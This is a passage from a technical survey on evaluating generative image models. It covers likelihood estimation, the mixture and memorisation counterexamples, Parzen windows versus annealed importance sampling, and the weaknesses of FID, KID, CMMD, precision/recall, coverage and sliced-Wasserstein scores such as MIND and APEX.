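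$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term is high if the decoder can reproduce the image from the proposed vectors. The second subtracts a penalty if those vectors differ from the noise the model normally draws.

Diffusion models have a similar bound. They also have a deterministic version of the denoising process, called the probability flow, which *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) describes as the link between diffusion models and normalizing flows. Adding up how much this process stretches space along an image's path gives a numerical estimate of the likelihood. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods to evaluate VDM, a diffusion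 model trained for likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the bound gave 2.66 bits per dimension and the probability flow gave 2.64.

Pixel values are whole numbers, so a density model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing an extremely narrow, tall peak on each possible value. This can make any of these numbers meaningless. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the usual remedy, which is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-density then can't exceed the average log-probability that a matching discrete model gives the original images. In base 2, the negative of that log-probability is the average number of bits needed to compress an image without loss. Likelihood therefore has a natural unit, which a critic value lacks.

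### Noise 99% of the time

To show that good likelihood doesn't require good samples, Theis and colleagues take a model $p$ with an excellent likelihood and a model $q$ that produces only white noise, and mix them:

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

Of every 100 samples from the mixture, about 99 are noise. But $q(x)$ is never negative, so

$$\log m(x) \ge \log p(x) - \log 100$$

The mixture loses at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, per image. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Log-likelihoods on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats between models. Spread over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Papers usually report two decimals, so rounding could hide the difference.

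Conversely, a model that stores the training images and returns them with imperceptible noise produces samples that look perfect, but it gives a very low likelihood to an unseen test image, which lies far from all the stored ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the nearest stored image differs from the test image by 0.1 at every pixel, then each pixel value contributes about $-\tfrac12 \cdot 10^2 + 3.7 \approx -46$ nats to the log-likelihood. The total for the image is about −142,000 nats, compared with 0 for a model that gives every possible image the same density.

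Using this copying model as $q$ in the mixture makes 99% of samples realistic and again lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats. Mixtures containing the same $p$ can therefore produce almost any samples without lowering the log-likelihood by more than this.

Nobody trains such mixtures, and in real models high likelihood and good samples might occur together. Theis and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation between likelihood and how often samples fooled people, but the study used only small image patches and models trained for likelihood. They warn that the correlation may vanish for models with other training objectives.

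The mixture with noise is also a good model for some purposes, such as filling in a missing part of a real photograph. If $p$ assigns the visible part a log-likelihood 1,000 nats higher than $q$ does, the mixture relies on $p$ almost completely, because the prior odds of 99 to 1 favor noise by only 4.6 nats. The mixture therefore does this task well, as its high likelihood suggests.

### Why Parzen windows fail

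Researchers long estimated a GAN's likelihood from its samples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 by placing a Gaussian on each sample, a method known as Parzen window or kernel density estimation. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) calls it the best approach available for models without an explicit density, but acknowledges that it performs poorly in high dimensions.

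The estimate is accurate only if some samples land close to each test image. In high dimensions almost none do, so the bumps have to be wide, which blurs the density until it no longer resembles the model's. Theis and colleagues tested this on patches of 6 by 6 pixels, using a Gaussian model whose likelihood they could calculate. Even for patches this small, the estimate would have needed an infeasible number of samples to come close to the true value.

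The rankings are wrong too. On handwritten digits, the 2014 GAN scores 225 nats and real training images score 243, but 10,000 cluster centres that Theis and colleagues found with k-means score 313. The model that outputs these centres has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity, since it can produce only 10,000 exact images. Cluster centres are averages of images, and averages tend to be closer to a test image than other real images are. This is also why cluster centres had such a low batch Wasserstein distance from real faces.

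### Annealed importance sampling

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, found a much more accurate method. For a GAN, it still has to assume that the model adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$ to each generated image, which gives the density

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int p(z)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\, G(z),\, \sigma^2 I)\,dz$$

Averaging over randomly drawn $z$ is the same as using Parzen windows, and it fails because hardly any random $z$ produces an image close to $x$. Annealed importance sampling moves towards suitable values in small steps:

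1. Draw $z$ from the usual noise distribution and give it a weight of 1.
2. Define a series of target distributions proportional to $p(z)\,p_\sigma(x|z)^\beta$, with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 1, so that matching the image matters more and more.
3. At each stage, multiply the weight by the ratio of the new target to the old one at the current $z$. Then move $z$ with a random procedure that preserves the new target.
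4. Repeat with new starting points and average the final weights.

Wu and colleagues used 10,000 stages and 16 starting points. They checked the accuracy on images that the models had generated. They knew a correct $z$ for each of these images, so they could also run the procedure backwards to get an upper bound. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 2 nats for five of the six models and by about 10 nats for the sixth, the larger GAN.

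The table shows log-likelihoods in nats on test digits, where higher is better. The number after each model is its number of noise inputs.

| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Parzen windows |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 | 991 | 351 |
| VAE, 10 | 705 | 409 |
| GAN, 50 | 627 | 300 |
| GAN, 10 | 329 | 260 |

Parzen window estimates rank the smaller VAE first, although its log-likelihood is almost 300 nats lower than the larger VAE's. The two GANs' log-likelihoods also differ by about 300 nats, but Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which GAN had the better samples.

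They also looked for the cause of the 364-nat gap between the larger GAN and the larger VAE. Copying the training data didn't explain it, since the GAN scored almost as well on test digits as on training digits. The GAN also produced digits in badly wrong proportions, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples, but producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers that digit's log-likelihood by at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. The GANs also failed to reproduce some individual images, even from the training set, which suggests that they had missed whole styles of handwriting.

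These log-likelihoods depend heavily on the noise assumption. A VAE whose noise level could vary from pixel to pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, more than twice the figure in the table. It could, for example, use very little noise at the edges of the image, where the pixels are always black. The log-likelihoods are therefore comparable only between models with the same kind of noise.

Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, applied the method to newer networks. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had an excellent FID of 1.88 but needed 7.27 bits per dimension. The diffusion model DDPM++ had an FID of 2.92 and needed 2.99 bits. Part of this gap probably comes from the added noise, which DDPM++ doesn't need. But with the same kind of noise, BigGAN-DiffAug needed only 6.68 bits despite a much worse FID of 8.7.

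### One network, two objectives

Invertible generators avoid the noise assumption. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, trained flows by maximum likelihood, as Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty, and with both objectives added together. Their results on CIFAR-10, with a Real NVP, agree with what Danihelka and colleagues found on faces:

| Training | Bits per dimension (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
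|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |

Grover and colleagues also plotted the Wasserstein loss and sample-quality scores during training. The loss fell as the scores rose, which supports the 2017 claim in one of the few direct numerical tests of it. Over the same updates, the likelihood mostly got worse. Anyone judging progress by likelihood would have stopped the run just as its samples were improving.

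The two objectives don't always conflict. On digits, combined training gave the best result on both measures. Its log-likelihood was 3,343 nats, compared with 3,335 for maximum likelihood alone and 1,604 for the Wasserstein GAN.

A model can also do well on both likelihood and sample score without being useful. Grover and colleagues placed a Gaussian on every training image and adjusted its width. At some widths, this model beat the Wasserstein GAN on both measures, for digits and for CIFAR-10, although it only returns noisy copies of the training images.

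### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Likelihood is even less suitable for judging single images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, at 2.39 bits per dimension compared with 3.46 (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). PixelCNN and a VAE did too. Glow gave the highest likelihood to images of a single uniform colour, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

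A model can assign higher likelihood to other data than to its training data, even when it fits the training data perfectly. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in many dimensions, so its log-density in each dimension is $-\tfrac12 x^2$ plus a constant. The training data have an average $x^2$ of 1. Data with the same mean but half the standard deviation have an average of 0.25, so their log-likelihood is 0.375 nats, or 0.54 bits, higher per dimension. These data lie closer to the peak of the density, in a region with so little volume that the model almost never produces samples there.

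House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation to show that these two facts predict the result for a simplified version of Glow. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as the explanation also predicts.

The same bias appears in newer models. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that using likelihood to pick the best of 12,000 generated ImageNet images favoured simple images with clean backgrounds over good ones. Friedman and Weiss found that a StyleGAN-XL trained only on herons assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new images of herons.

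Likelihood can still compare two models on the same images. A Glow trained on house numbers needed 2.06 bits per dimension to encode them, better than the 2.39 needed by a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. It is a mistake to compare the likelihoods that one model gives to different images.

### Likelihood against FID in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels, and its training loss is a weighted sum of the errors at each level. Weights that match the likelihood heavily emphasize the lowest noise levels, where the model has to predict exact pixel values. Researchers who want attractive images give more weight to high noise levels, where the model determines the overall structure. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking, as these CIFAR-10 results show (lower is better in both columns).

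| Model | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, trained for image quality | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| VDM, trained for likelihood | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| EDM at high noise, VDM at low noise | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| W-PCDM, likelihood weights | 2.35 | 6.23 |
| W-PCDM, image-quality weights | 10.31 | 2.42 |
| MuLAN | 2.55 | 17.62 |

The first three rows come from Esfandiari and colleagues, who joined two finished models without further training. EDM does most of the denoising, and VDM takes over once the remaining noise is almost imperceptible. They chose the switching point by trying several, so the tiny improvements over both originals mean little. But replacing EDM's last steps with VDM's saved 0.58 bits per dimension, or about 1,780 bits per image, with almost no effect on FID. Most of the difference in likelihood between EDM and VDM therefore concerns detail that people can hardly see.

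The other rows come from a comparison in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025). With the image-quality weights, W-PCDM, which generates images in stages, had a much better FID, but its likelihood was worse than the 8 bits of a model that assigns every image the same probability.

Small changes in the training loss can have unpredictable effects on FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) examines ensembles, which combine the outputs of several diffusion models. The ensembles improved the loss but did not reliably improve FID. Random disturbances that changed the loss by a similar amount made FID vary chaotically.

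Many image generators run diffusion on a compressed version of the image, so the losses of different models may not be on a common scale. Stretching the compressed space to twice its size in every dimension halves the density once per dimension, which adds one bit per dimension to the negative log-likelihood without changing the images. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation between diffusion loss and FID across models with different compressed spaces.

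### The case for likelihood

Likelihood still does several things that sample-based scores do badly, such as penalising mode dropping, which a person looking at samples may never notice. Suppose a model omits a kind of image that makes up 1% of the data, and assigns those images a log-likelihood 2,000 nats lower than a complete model would. Its average log-likelihood falls by 20 nats. If it instead produces those images ten times too rarely, the average falls by just 0.023 nats, so wrong proportions barely affect likelihood. Even 20 nats is only about 0.01 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, which a slightly better prediction of pixel noise could offset. Looking at the likelihood of each kind of image separately is therefore a safer way to find missing kinds than looking at the overall average.

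Likelihood also reveals copying, because a model that memorises assigns much higher likelihood to training images than to test images. Likelihood needs no pretrained classifier, so it works equally well for sound, text or detector measurements.

Likelihood also allows comparisons between very different models, such as a flow and an autoregressive model, as long as the data are identical. This condition is easy to break. For example, two versions of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels are in circulation, and Shen and colleagues list one method, i-DODE, at 3.44 bits on one and 3.69 on the other. The way likelihood is estimated also matters. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, the standard bound gave 2.69 bits and their new one gave 2.50. The new bound leaves out a small error term, and its value depends on how much noise the process starts with. With less initial noise, the new bound gave 2.78 bits,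 although FID was slightly better.

Compression can be used to check such estimates, since the length of a compressed file doesn't depend on the choice of bound. Shen and colleagues report that their model compressed CIFAR-10 to 2.57 bits per dimension, compared with 2.72 for VDM and 2.37 for W-PCDM.

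## How do scores based on pretrained features work, and where do they fail?

These scores compare images using the features of a network trained for another task, usually recognising objects. The most common one, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), is a transport distance with a simple formula. But it uses only the mean and covariance of the features, so generated images can get a perfect score even when they are very different from the real ones. FID also depends on how many images researchers generate and which network they use.

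### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted an automatic substitute for human judges. They ran each generated image through Inception, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. For an image $x$, it outputs a probability $p(y|x)$ for each class $y$. A clear picture of one object should get a confident answer, and a varied set of pictures should get many different answers. The Inception Score combines the two:

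$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the average of the class probabilities over all generated images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the logarithm of the score equals the uncertainty about a random image's class minus the average uncertainty that remains after the classifier has processed the image. The score is 1 if the classifier gives every image the same class probabilities. Its maximum is 1,000, reached when the classifier is certain about every image and all classes are equally common.

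The main fault is that the formula doesn't use real images. A generator that just repeats one perfect picture per class scores 1,000. Barratt and Sharma give a one-dimensional example with data from two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and 1. The classifier is unsure about real data near 0, so the real distribution scores less than 2, the maximum for two classes. A generator can approach 2 by putting half its output at a very large negative number and half at a very large positive one, where real data almost never occur.

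The score also depends on details of the classifier. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with two versions of Inception whose accuracy differed by half a percentage point, and got 9.74 and 10.85. These scores differ by more than 11%, while the improvement Gulrajani and colleagues reported in 2017, from 7.72 to 7.86, was under 2%. The classifier is also poorly suited to CIFAR-10. Its average uncertainty was 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.97 for ImageNet photographs and 6.51 for random pixels.

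### FID as a transport distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to include the real images in the comparison. They computed it as follows.

1. Run the real training images through Inception-v3, and for each image record the 2,048 outputs of the last pooling layer, which comes shortly before the class probabilities.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_r$ of these feature vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
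3. Generate 50,000 images and compute $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ in the same way.
4. Combine the four quantities, where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

This formula solves a transport problem. The Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$ differs from $W_1$ in that the cost of moving mass is the square of the distance:

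$$W_2^2(P,Q) = \inf_\gamma \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\|x-y\|^2$$

If both distributions are Gaussian, the optimal transport plan stretches one into the shape of the other and shifts it into place, and the FID formula gives the mean squared distance that points move. FID is therefore the squared $W_2$ between two Gaussians, one fitted to the real features and one to the generated features. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes it as a "computationally convenient Gaussian proxy" for a Wasserstein-type distance. FID compares learned features instead of pixels and uses a formula instead of a critic, so there is no critic to train and no slope limit to enforce.

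Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging CelebA faces in six ways: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, random black and white pixels, and replacing some faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose with the severity of the damage in all six cases. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or improved as the damage got worse. Replacing faces with ImageNet photographs, for example, makes a set of faces worse but adds recognisable objects from many classes, which raises the Inception Score.

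### Two examples in one dimension

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and another with mean 1 and variance 4 have standard deviations 1 and 2. Their means and standard deviations each differ by 1, so the distance is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. The transport plan gives the same answer, because it moves each point $x$ by $1+x$ to $1+2x$, and the average of $(1+x)^2$ is 2 when $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

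A standard Gaussian and a fair coin with sides labeled −1 and +1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the score between them is 0. But the distributions are very different, since the coin produces only two values and the Gaussian practically never produces either of them exactly. Without the Gaussian fit, the transport cost would be about 0.40, because the optimal plan moves the Gaussian's positive points to +1 and its negative points to −1.

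*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives a similar example for any number of features. The FID between a standard Gaussian and a uniform distribution from $-\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt3$ in each dimension is 0. Switching to a different feature network doesn't help, because FID still reduces the features to a mean and a covariance.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, showed that such failures can involve real image files. They proved that a suitably weighted set of at most $2d$ points can match the mean and covariance of any distribution of $d$ features, which gives an FID of 0. In one dimension, this construction gives the fair coin. For Inception's 2,048 features, it needs 4,096 points. They took 4,096 copies of a single image and altered each copy so that its features moved towards one of those points. The FID fell to 11% of its original value, although the copies still looked identical.

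### The number of images changes the score

The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million different entries, and researchers usually estimate it from 50,000 images. Errors in this estimate raise the FID. Errors in the sample mean raise it too, whether the mean is too high or too low, because the score squares the difference between means. Even a perfect generator therefore has an FID above 0. *APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) compared small random groups of real photographs from the COCO collection and found an average FID of 59 between groups.

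A constant excess would leave rankings intact, but Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 that it differs between models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, write the average estimate from $n$ images as

$$\text{FID from } n \text{ images} \approx \text{true FID} + \frac{a}{n}$$

where $a$ depends on the model. Suppose model A has a true FID of 2.0 and $a = 60{,}000$, while model B has 2.3 and $a = 30{,}000$. With 50,000 images, A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.9, so the worse model wins. With 300,000 images, A scores 2.2 and B scores 2.4, which is the right order.

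Chong and Forsyth proposed estimating FID∞, the score at an infinite sample size. Chen and colleagues describe a simple version in which researchers compute FID on a third of the images and on the other two thirds, then double the second result and subtract the first. For model A with 60,000 images, the two results would be 5.0 and 3.5, and $2\times3.5-5.0$ recovers the true value of 2.0.

Chen and colleagues found better corrections. On ImageNet, one of them was about as accurate with 10,000 generated images as FID∞ was with 50,000, when both were compared with estimates from 300,000 images. Their theory assumes that the features are exactly Gaussian. Corrections like these remove sampling error, but the coin in the earlier example would still score 0.

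FID also varies with the random seed used in training. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same diffusion-type model 25 times with different seeds and scored ten sets of samples from each. The scores ranged from 33.6 to 35.7. Retraining changed FID about three times as much as drawing new samples from the same network, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.14. Generating more images from one trained network therefore can't show whether the training recipe is better or the run was lucky. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating FID differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive.

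### Features from an object classifier

Inception's features distinguish ImageNet classes, so FID partly measures whether two sets contain the same mix of those classes. According to Dufour and colleagues, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed that matching this mix more closely lowers FID without changing how good the images look. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* says the effect can be especially misleading for faces, since portraits have a very different mix of classes from ImageNet.

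Suppose Inception detects a hat in 10% of real portraits but only 5% of generated ones. Selecting generated portraits with hats more often could lower the FID without improving any of the faces.

A classifier also learns to ignore some things that people notice. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition become insensitive to texture and sharpness, because they must label a blurred cat as a cat. It applies the same objection to newer feature networks. The insensitivity is only partial, since FID rose with blur in Heusel and colleagues' tests. Conversely, FID reacts to technical details of image processing. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* reports that the resizing method and JPEG compression both change the score, and that in extreme cases degrading the images can improve it.

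### Kernel scores: KID and CMMD

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from 2018, and CMMD, from 2024, compare feature vectors in pairs instead of fitting Gaussians. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real images, $y$ and $y'$ those of two generated images, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. The result is positive if images are more similar on average within the two sets than between them. With $k(x,y) = -\|x-y\|$, this is the energy distance that Bellemare and colleagues proposed for training.

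KID keeps the Inception features and uses a polynomial kernel, typically

$$k(x,y) = \Big(\frac{x^\top y}{d}+1\Big)^3$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The average runs over pairs of different images and leaves out each image's similarity to itself, so the expected score doesn't depend on the number of images. This repairs the bias of FID, though small samples still make KID noisy.

KID also needs no Gaussian assumption, but with this kernel it doesn't solve the coin problem. With one feature, multiplying out the kernel gives

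$$\mathrm{KID} = 3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2$$

where $\Delta m_j$ is the difference between the two averages of $x^j$. The coin and the standard Gaussian both have averages of 0, 1 and 0 for $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, so KID is 0 as well. They first differ in the average of $x^4$, which is 1 for the coin and 3 for the Gaussian. Compared with FID, the cubic kernel adds sensitivity to lopsided distributions.

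CMMD changes both the features and the kernel. The features come from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, so they aren't tied to 1,000 classes. The kernel is Gaussian:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

With this kernel, the exact score is 0 only if the two feature distributions are identical. Otherwise, its size depends heavily on the width $\sigma$. The coin and the Gaussian score 0.044 with $\sigma = 1$, but less than a millionth with $\sigma = 10$, because at that width all the points look almost equally similar. Berthet and colleagues list the choice of width as a drawback of MMD, along with the computation needed to compare every pair of images.

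### Precision and recall

All these scores combine fidelity and diversity into one number. Precision and recall measure them separately. A common version from 2019 uses the distances between neighbouring feature vectors.

1. Compute the features of equally many real and generated images.
2. Draw a ball around each real feature vector, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. A usual choice for $k$ is 3.
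3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated feature vectors in the same way, using their generated neighbours.
5. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated ball.

Together, the balls approximate the region that a set of images occupies. Suppose the real data consist of two groups, one at 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 10, 11 and 12. With $k = 1$, every real ball has a radius of 1. A generator that misses the second group produces 0.2, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.7. All four samples lie inside real balls, so precision is 1. The generated balls have a radius of 0.5 and contain only three of the six real points, so recall is 0.5.

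Recall can be far too high if a generated image is far from all the others. If we add a nonsensical sample at 20, its nearest generated neighbour is at 1.7, so its ball has a radius of 18.3 and contains the whole second group. Recall rises from 0.5 to 1, although the new sample resembles nothing in the data, and precision falls from 1 to 0.8.

### Density and coverage

Coverage, a replacement for recall proposed in 2020, uses only the balls around real images and measures the share of them that contain at least one generated image. In the example, coverage is 0.5 both before and after the nonsensical sample appears, because that sample lies in none of these balls. Researchers can also build the balls once and reuse them for every model.

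Density is the corresponding replacement for precision. It is the average number of balls around real images that contain each generated image, divided by $k$. A real photograph that is unlike all the others has a very large ball, and precision treats any bad sample inside it as realistic. With density, such a sample counts for only $1/k$. A sample in a crowded region lies in many balls and can count for more than 1, so density can exceed 1.

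Coverage also has a weakness, because one generated image can cover many real ones. Suppose a generator produces one sample at 1 and five at 11. The sample at 1 lies in the balls around 0, 1 and 2, and the samples at 11 cover the other half of the real data. Coverage is therefore 1, its maximum, even though only a sixth of the samples fall near the first half.

*CADMA* (2026) fixes this by pairing each real image with at most one generated image inside its ball, and using each generated image at most once. In the example, four of the six real points can be paired, so the score is 0.67. The paper also tests the score on seven groups of points, gradually moving generated samples from six of the groups into the seventh so that the correct score is known. CADMA was wrong by 0.019 on average, and coverage and recall by about 0.2. Tests like this favour a method designed for uneven proportions,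 but the example shows that coverage does have this fault.

Precision and recall can show whether a drop in FID came from better fidelity or greater diversity, which FID alone doesn't distinguish. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) trained a one-step generator on flower photographs and replaced its loss with one that is less sensitive to bad matches. FID fell from 31.2 to 13.9. Precision rose from 0.79 to 0.93, while recall hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.73, so the improvement was almost entirely in fidelity. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) lowered the FID of the pMF-H generator from 2.29 to 0.77 with further training. Here recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and precision fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77.

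### Sorting instead of fitting: MIND and APEX

Two proposals from 2026 return to optimal transport without fitting Gaussians. Both use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which replaces one hard transport problem in thousands of dimensions with many easy one-dimensional problems. Sorting both sets of values solves each of these, because the optimal plan pairs the smallest value in one set with the smallest in the other, and so on in order.

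Berthet and colleagues' Monge Inception Distance (MIND) works like this:

1. Compute the Inception features of equally many real and generated images, for example 5,000 of each.
2. Choose a random direction $u$ in feature space and project every feature vector onto it, which gives one number per image.
3. Sort the real numbers and the generated numbers, and average the squared differences between values of the same rank.
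4. Repeat for 100 to 1,000 directions, average the results and multiply by $3d$, or about 6,000. This last factor brings the values close to those of FID.

For the coin and the standard Gaussian, this gives $3 \times 0.40 \approx 1.2$ instead of 0. The exact score is 0 only for identical distributions. Unlike the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the sliced version doesn't need exponentially more samples as the number of features grows.

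With many features, however, very different distributions can have a score close to 0. If each of 2,048 features were an independent fair coin flip, a random projection would be a weighted sum of 2,048 flips, which is almost exactly Gaussian. The MIND score between these features and a standard Gaussian would then be below 0.001, even with unlimited samples.

In tests on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, MIND reliably separated generated from real images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also better than FID at ordering sets of altered images by the strength of a blur, the opacity of five semi-transparent squares placed on each image, or the share of faces mixed in. MMD did equally well in these tests from 5,000 samples, so MIND's main advantages over MMD are that it needs less memory and has no kernel width to choose. Computing MIND took less than a hundredth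 of the time that FID took. In the attack with 4,096 copies of one image, 31% of the original MIND score remained, compared with 12% for MMD and 11% for FID, so MIND was less affected but still easy to fool.

APEX, by Gallegati and colleagues, applies the sliced distance to newer features. One version uses CLIP, and the other combines the outputs of an early, a middle and a late layer of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, so that the score reflects fine texture as well as content. The researchers tested both versions on everyday photographs, faces, skin lesions, chest X-rays, satellite images and AI-generated pictures. They damaged the images in various ways and checked whether each score rose clearly above its normal variation between undamaged samples.

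| Score | Features | Distance | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-CLIP | CLIP | Sliced Wasserstein | 96.7% |
| CMMD | CLIP | MMD | 96.7% |
| APEX-DINO | DINOv2 | Sliced Wasserstein | 93.3% |
| MMD on DINOv2 | DINOv2 | MMD | 93.3% |
| KID | Inception | MMD | 89.4% |
| FID | Inception | Fréchet | 87.2% |

The choice of features mattered more for detection than the choice of distance. On average, scores that used the same features detected the same or nearly the same share of the damage, whichever distance they used. But the sliced distance made the results more consistent. Relative to their size, APEX-CLIP's scores varied two to five times less between random samples than CMMD's, and they reacted more similarly to the same damage in different datasets.

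### When FID becomes the training loss

A score stops being independent evidence once researchers train a model on it. Yang and colleagues trained a generator on FID, which people had considered impractical because each FID estimate takes tens of thousands of images. They kept running averages of the features from many earlier batches and adjusted the generator using only the current batch. Their best FID on ImageNet was 0.72. Real validation photographs, which aren't in the training set, have an FID of 1.68 from the training photographs. As measured by FID, the generated images are closer to the training data than new real photographs are.

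To check whether the improvement was general, Yang and colleagues measured the same kind of distance in six feature spaces, including those of Inception, CLIP and DINOv2. They divided each result by the distance for real validation images and averaged the six ratios, so real images score 1. For a small generator called JiT-B, training on Inception features lowered FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised the average ratio from 15.7 to 22.5. Training another generator on DINOv2 features raised FID from 3.31 to 4.89 but lowered the average ratio from 13.7 to 8.5. They also found that their lowest-FID model didn't produce the best-looking samples.

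Yang and colleagues' most successful recipe trains on three feature spaces at once. All three are among the six in the average, so the average overstates the improvement. CLIP is a fairer test because they never trained on it, and one generator's ratio in CLIP's feature space still fell from 23.3 to 9.8. Each ratio also relies on fitted Gaussians, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

### What papers report now

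FID remains the standard score in 2026. *AdvFD* (2026) describes Fréchet distances as standard tools for evaluating image generation, and Dufour and colleagues say FID has persisted partly because there is a decade of comparable numbers. Vashist and Li report FID with precision and recall. Yang and colleagues add the Inception Score and their own average ratio. They recomputed all five scores for many published ImageNet models, using 50,000 images from each, and the table shows a few of these models. Lower is better for FID and the average ratio, and higher is better for the others.

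| | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 232 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 261 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 3.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 298 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 3.04 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 267 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, further trained | 0.77 | 310 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.89 |

All four models score better than real photographs on the Inception Score and precision, and three also do on FID. A model can get high precision by avoiding the unusual pictures that real photographs include. RAE-XL's FID is about 0.9% lower than REPA-E's, but that difference is too small to count under Dufour and colleagues' rule, and the average ratio ranks the two in the opposite order. Most papers still report one FID from one trained model, whereas Dufour and colleagues recommend training each model several times and reporting the spread.

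## How well do these scores agree with people and detect copied data?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) agrees poorly with people about which models produce realistic images, although computing it with a newer feature network makes it agree much better. Automatic tests for copied training images do worse, since none of the three in a 2023 comparison could reliably distinguish copying from other faults. People can't replace the scores entirely, because someone who judges one image at a time can't tell how varied a model's images are.

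### How people judge realism

In 2017, Arjovsky and colleagues checked the critic value against their own impression of the samples. A more careful check needs many people and a fixed procedure, such as HYPE (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation), which Zhou, Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2019. Participants look at real and generated images one at a time and decide which are real. In one version, each image appears for a fraction of a second, and the test measures how long people need to spot the fakes. In the other, they have unlimited time, and the result is the human error rate, the share of images they get wrong.

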